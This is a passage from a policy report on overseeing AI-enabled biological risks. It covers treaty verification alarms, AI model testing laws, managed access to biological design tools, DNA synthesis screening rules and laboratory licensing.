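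Analysts could also treat missing information as a separate finding, so that they don't mistake it for evidence of compliance. But a state's information may be missing because the state is poor. At a SIPRI workshop in November 2025, a representative of one BWC member pointed to the gap between countries that can afford the computers and security AI systems need and those that can't. Help with equipment and training under Article X and grants for translating and preparing reports would reduce this gap.

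**Control by one state** may be the hardest of these problems to solve politically. Trump promised a system everyone could trust, but the United States has invited others to join one that it leads. On 27 October 2025, five days after offering its suite of tools, it told the First Committee that it "rejects all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In the same speech, its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. The two positions are compatible, but a country such as Iran or Cuba will want to know who could switch the system off, change what it looks for or exempt American laboratories. Fluegel's plan to attract Trump by exporting American AI would add to this worry.

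Guthrie noted that the system would probably work better if intelligence agencies gave it classified information to learn from, but that a shared model might leak that information. If the agencies instead kept the information in a private version, other governments would again have to take American conclusions on trust.

An open model would solve some of this. Any state could download it, run it on the same public data and check whether it got the same alarm. States from different political groups could also write a common set of tests and publish the results for every proposed system. But a cheating government could download the model too, and adjust its purchases and publications until the alarm stopped. The designers could keep some tests and data secret to prevent this, but members would still face a smaller version of the original problem because they would have to agree on who keeps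 the secrets.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks governments should decide what verification is for before they design tools for it, and that the discussion so far has reversed this order. She made the argument in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), delivered to the First Committee three weeks after Trump's speech. She thinks AI can "augment, but not replace" declarations, consultations and, where necessary, visits, and cites a study by VERTIC and King's that found no single measure could ensure compliance.

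An alarm could lead to a question under Article V. The Georgetown article suggests a procedure in which the government concerned would receive a notice with the reasons for the alarm and have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, the states involved would hold formal consultations. If the cause was a lack of staff or training, the state would get help. A health ministry could probably tolerate a polite question every few years even if 99% of such questions were unfounded, though accusations with that error rate would be intolerable.

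Who sends the notice would matter. Iran already objects to letting the ISU draw on open sources, so there is no consensus for having the ISU send notices. The verification group in the draft now before delegates could test the procedure if they agree to create it in December. A few willing governments could start sooner by sending notices only to one another. They would learn how many alarms have an ordinary explanation, though the states that worry them most would be unlikely to take part.

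## What oversight is possible outside the treaties?

The notices and alarms proposed for the BWC would go to governments. Most AI models, DNA suppliers and automated laboratories belong to companies and universities, which neither treaty binds directly. A government can regulate these organizations without waiting for the BWC's members to reach consensus, and several have begun to. They can regulate the model that generates a design, the supplier that turns it into DNA, or the laboratory where people work with the result.

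### How a treaty duty reaches a private company

Article IV of the BWC and the CWC's requirement for criminal laws already make states responsible for controlling private companies and people. The UN Security Council added a broader duty in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, soon after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's black market in nuclear technology. The resolution requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws to stop "non-state actors" from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials at home and at its borders. It also binds Egypt, Israel and Syria, which are outside the BWC.

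Whether the resolution covers an AI model depends partly on each country's control list. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that someone could use to design a weapon, if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government would have to control a virus-design model if it put the model on its list, but could otherwise claim that it had no specific duty under the resolution to do so. A Security Council committee collects national reports and connects states that need help with states that offer it, but it can't impose fines.

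None of these texts explains what an adequate law on AI would contain. UNIDIR reports that speakers at a Geneva event in August suggested that tools for screening DNA orders and assessing laboratories could help states carry out Article IV. States could use such tools now, whatever happens to the draft in December.

### Testing and regulating AI models

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested advanced models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers try to get a model to help with dangerous tasks and tell the company where its safeguards failed. The European Union, California and New York have put duties on developers into law:

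| Measure | Who is bound | What it requires | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American testing | Developers that agree to it | Access for government testers | No fine; either side can end the arrangement |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Testing, risk reduction, security, reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
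| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety plan, risk assessments, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | A published safety plan, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

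These laws leave most of the testing to the developers, although the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form, so it focuses on what a model adds, which is also what uplift researchers measure.

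Specialised biology models mostly fall outside these rules because they take less computation to train. The EU presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Evo 2, one of the models used to design the bacteriophages, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴, about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one. The EU can also designate models below its threshold, but only if they are general-purpose, which a genome model may not be. President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

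It is too early to know whether the laws reduce the danger. The EU's duties date from August 2025 and its power to fine from August 2026. The evidence that testing finds faults is better, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both repaired weaknesses that the two institutes reported. But repairing a safeguard does not necessarily prevent an attack, and Anthropic's September cases showed that a filter can let a lot through when its designers expected a different kind of user.

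The INHR and CNAS group wants governments to consider what should happen when testing shows that a model has a dangerous ability. It also suggests that investors make biosecurity training a condition of funding AI start-ups. This condition could apply to a start-up long before it trained a model large enough to fall under California's law.

### Managed access to biological tools and data

Managed access lets a developer share a biological design tool without publishing it. The developer can run the tool on its own servers for registered users, offer the riskier functions only to scientists whose identity and institution it has checked, and keep records of use. The safety framework that Geoffrey Otim proposed in January would have set common international levels of access, but for now each developer sets its own.

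Developers can also control the data. The makers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data to limit what the model learned about them. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an interviewee named Guerra proposes tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Biologists are used to sharing data freely, and Axios warns that restrictions could slow research. How much they slowed it would depend on how much data was restricted and how quickly scientists could get approval.

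Treating every tool alike would be wasteful. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, focuses on tools that help people design or alter biology, especially when AI agents operate them. It largely leaves aside software for harmless classification or quality control.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, have tried to identify which individual AI biological tools warrant concern with a Global Risk Index. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 Red, meaning high concern. Several of the 13 could perform functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. Another 15 were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 received neither rating. Because the index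 covers advanced tools, the share rated Red (23%) does not apply to biology software as a whole.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues write in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index's ratings take into account a tool's capability for misuse, its maturity and its availability. They object that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed or show which national rules cover them. Naming the 13 would help an attacker choose among them, so there is good reason to withhold the names, but other scientists can't dispute a rating without them. An index of this kind also measures what a tool might do for a capable user, not how often anyone has misused one.

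RAND is turning the index into a continuously updated observatory. Software would search the web for new tools, a language model would sort them, and experts would review the ones that looked risky. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would get the details. A calculator would let developers enter a model's characteristics and get an estimate of its risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the estimate will not be a safety certificate. It is not binding, and a developer eager to publish has an incentive to enter answers that make the model look safer. The estimates would have more influence if funders or journals asked to see them and had somebody check the inputs.

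### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. Under synthesis screening, the supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. It can then fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and biological capability. Screening orders is useful because it applies regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

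US policy on nucleic acid screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal money for life-science research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those terms, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, part of the US health department. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

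NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who takes federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen orders above a minimum length with software that NIST has verified
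- confirm who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines may run a job only if a verified screener has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has approved. NIST will also maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screeners with mock attacks. The 2024 terms relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

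A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor their own purchasing. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

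A company or private laboratory that takes no federal money may still buy from anyone. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out its duties. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but shared this doubt about funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of *Science*'s reporting. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

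Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories include scientists, security experts, former White House officials and, according to ChinaTalk, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored bills in both chambers, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

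Britain published voluntary screening guidance for synthetic nucleic acids in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but they will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt the act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares these efforts with New Zealand's and argues that American market rules may spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers would have to adopt American checks to sell to American customers.

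Small suppliers may struggle to pay for screening software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Switzerland, offers them an open-source program called the Common Mechanism. According to UNIDIR, the program and IBBIS's Global DNA Synthesis Map together give suppliers a basis for screening that covers more than 50 regulatory frameworks. Because the software is free, cost is a weaker reason not to screen, though suppliers still need staff to judge flagged orders.

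Nobody appears to have published a count of attacks that screening has stopped, and a refused customer's intentions would often remain unknown anyway. In 2025 researchers showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned sequences could evade screening software, and screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times. This is a good reason for regular outside testing, because a screener that passes one test may fail a later one.

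Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out its targets for screening. Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, and coverage stops at 80%, then 28% of suppliers would still miss a dangerous order or not screen for one. Even so, meeting these targets would be a considerable improvement on current screening.

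### Licensing laboratories

Laboratory rules long predate the current worry about AI. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it may hold listed "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria. Inspectors check its safety and security, and the FBI vets the people with access. Violators can lose their registration, pay fines or go to prison. But only laboratories that hold listed agents must register under these rules, and the country has no general licence for biological laboratories. A newly designed organism might not be on the list, much as a new poison would be missing from the CWC's schedules.

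Some of the evidence on licensing is discouraging. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* recounts that the US Defense Department unknowingly shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories at home and abroad for years, and that officials have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident. In Reedley, California, a city inspector found one in 2022 after noticing a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Licensing improves the conduct of laboratories that apply for a licence, but governments need tip-offs, purchase records or observant inspectors to find the others.

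Remote laboratories make oversight harder still. An operator has to follow local biosafety rules, but those mostly cover the organisms in the laboratory and the people handling them. The customer may be in another country, using an AI agent to send the instructions. The INHR and CNAS group therefore wants safety tests to cover models, robots and other tools working together, since each might look harmless alone.

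For now, the people who work in these laboratories offer some protection. Staff had to keep the laboratory running even in the project where GPT-5 directed 36,000 experiments, according to Hindustan Times. An employee who loads the machines can question an odd request, and the operator can require the customer to explain it before work begins. This safeguard will weaken if automation leaves fewer employees to question requests.

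The World Health Organization's Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool takes a gentler approach. It has one version for governments and another for institutions. Users answer questions step by step and receive a risk score with a list of priorities. The tool builds on a framework that WHO published in 2022. SCI's *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks and unlock benefits* lists the framework's three pillars as biosafety, laboratory security and oversight of dual-use research. The tool was still forthcoming when WHO's *Q&A on governing dual-use research* (2026) appeared in February, but its developers presented it in Geneva in August.

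No state has to use the tool, and a bad score carries no penalty. That may encourage honest answers, because a health ministry can admit that it has no law on dual-use research without inviting an accusation. The same conditions also limit what outsiders can learn from the score. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use* describes how WHO piloted the underlying framework in Africa, but the tool itself is too new for anyone to know whether laboratories that use it become safer.

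### Copies, borders and costs

A company can close a customer's account, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The downloaded copy doesn't include the filters on the company's servers, and users can alter it. Supporters of controls reply that governments can still influence the next release, which will usually be more capable. They also point to later checks, since a person with an unrestricted model still needs DNA and somewhere to work. If only a minority of tools are as worrying as RAND's 13, developers could hold those back and keep publishing the rest. This is a reasonable compromise for new models, but it doesn't address any dangerous ones already in circulation.

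National rules also differ, so a buyer refused in one country may find a supplier in another. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and notes that Chinese developers release more of their models openly. Hopkins's argument about market access applies to Chinese firms that want American customers, but a firm that sells only at home can ignore American rules. ChinaTalk therefore proposes adding synthesis screening to the agenda of American–Chinese talks on AI. Screening would not require either country to slow its AI development, and neither has an obvious interest in letting strangers buy dangerous DNA. The proposal looks much more achievable than inspections of military laboratories.

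Part of the burden of oversight falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new American policy to create an enormous workload for biosafety officers, according to 王. Suppliers complain that careful firms lose business to careless ones. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would help careful firms, because firms that refused to screen would lose access to the largest market. But a mandate would not reduce the workload of biosafety officers. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, large suppliers might welcome requirements that a small rival couldn't afford.

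The burden is heavier for a poorer country with few biosafety specialists. WHO's framework calls for technical and financial support for such countries, according to UNB's *WHO launches framework to safely unlock benefits of life sciences*, but someone has to provide the money. Hindustan Times suggests that India could sell affordable maintenance of biosecurity systems to developing countries, as it has done with digital identity and payments. A supplier outside the West might also ease suspicions that safeguards are disguised export controls.

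Companies may drop voluntary promises when their finances or leadership change. The INHR and CNAS group accepts that governments may need to mandate good practice where competition keeps companies from adopting it voluntarily. Official policies can be fragile too. American screening rules were unsettled for the 18 months between Trump's order and the new policy, which a future president could also rewrite. A statute would be harder to undo. But *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats as underdeveloped, so a legislature that hurries could make a weak measure permanent.

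### When the government is the one breaking the rules

A state with a secret weapons programme can license its own laboratory, make its own DNA and run an AI model on its own computers, without any company monitoring it. Resolution 1540 offers little help here because its definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, Patrick and Barton (2024) therefore want DNA screening and AI safeguards alongside a stronger BWC, with better monitoring and penalties for states that break it.

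Private controls could still inconvenience such a programme. If its scientists ordered DNA from abroad or used a foreign chatbot, they would leave records with companies that their government doesn't control. The scientists could avoid this by doing everything themselves, but that would take longer and require more staff.
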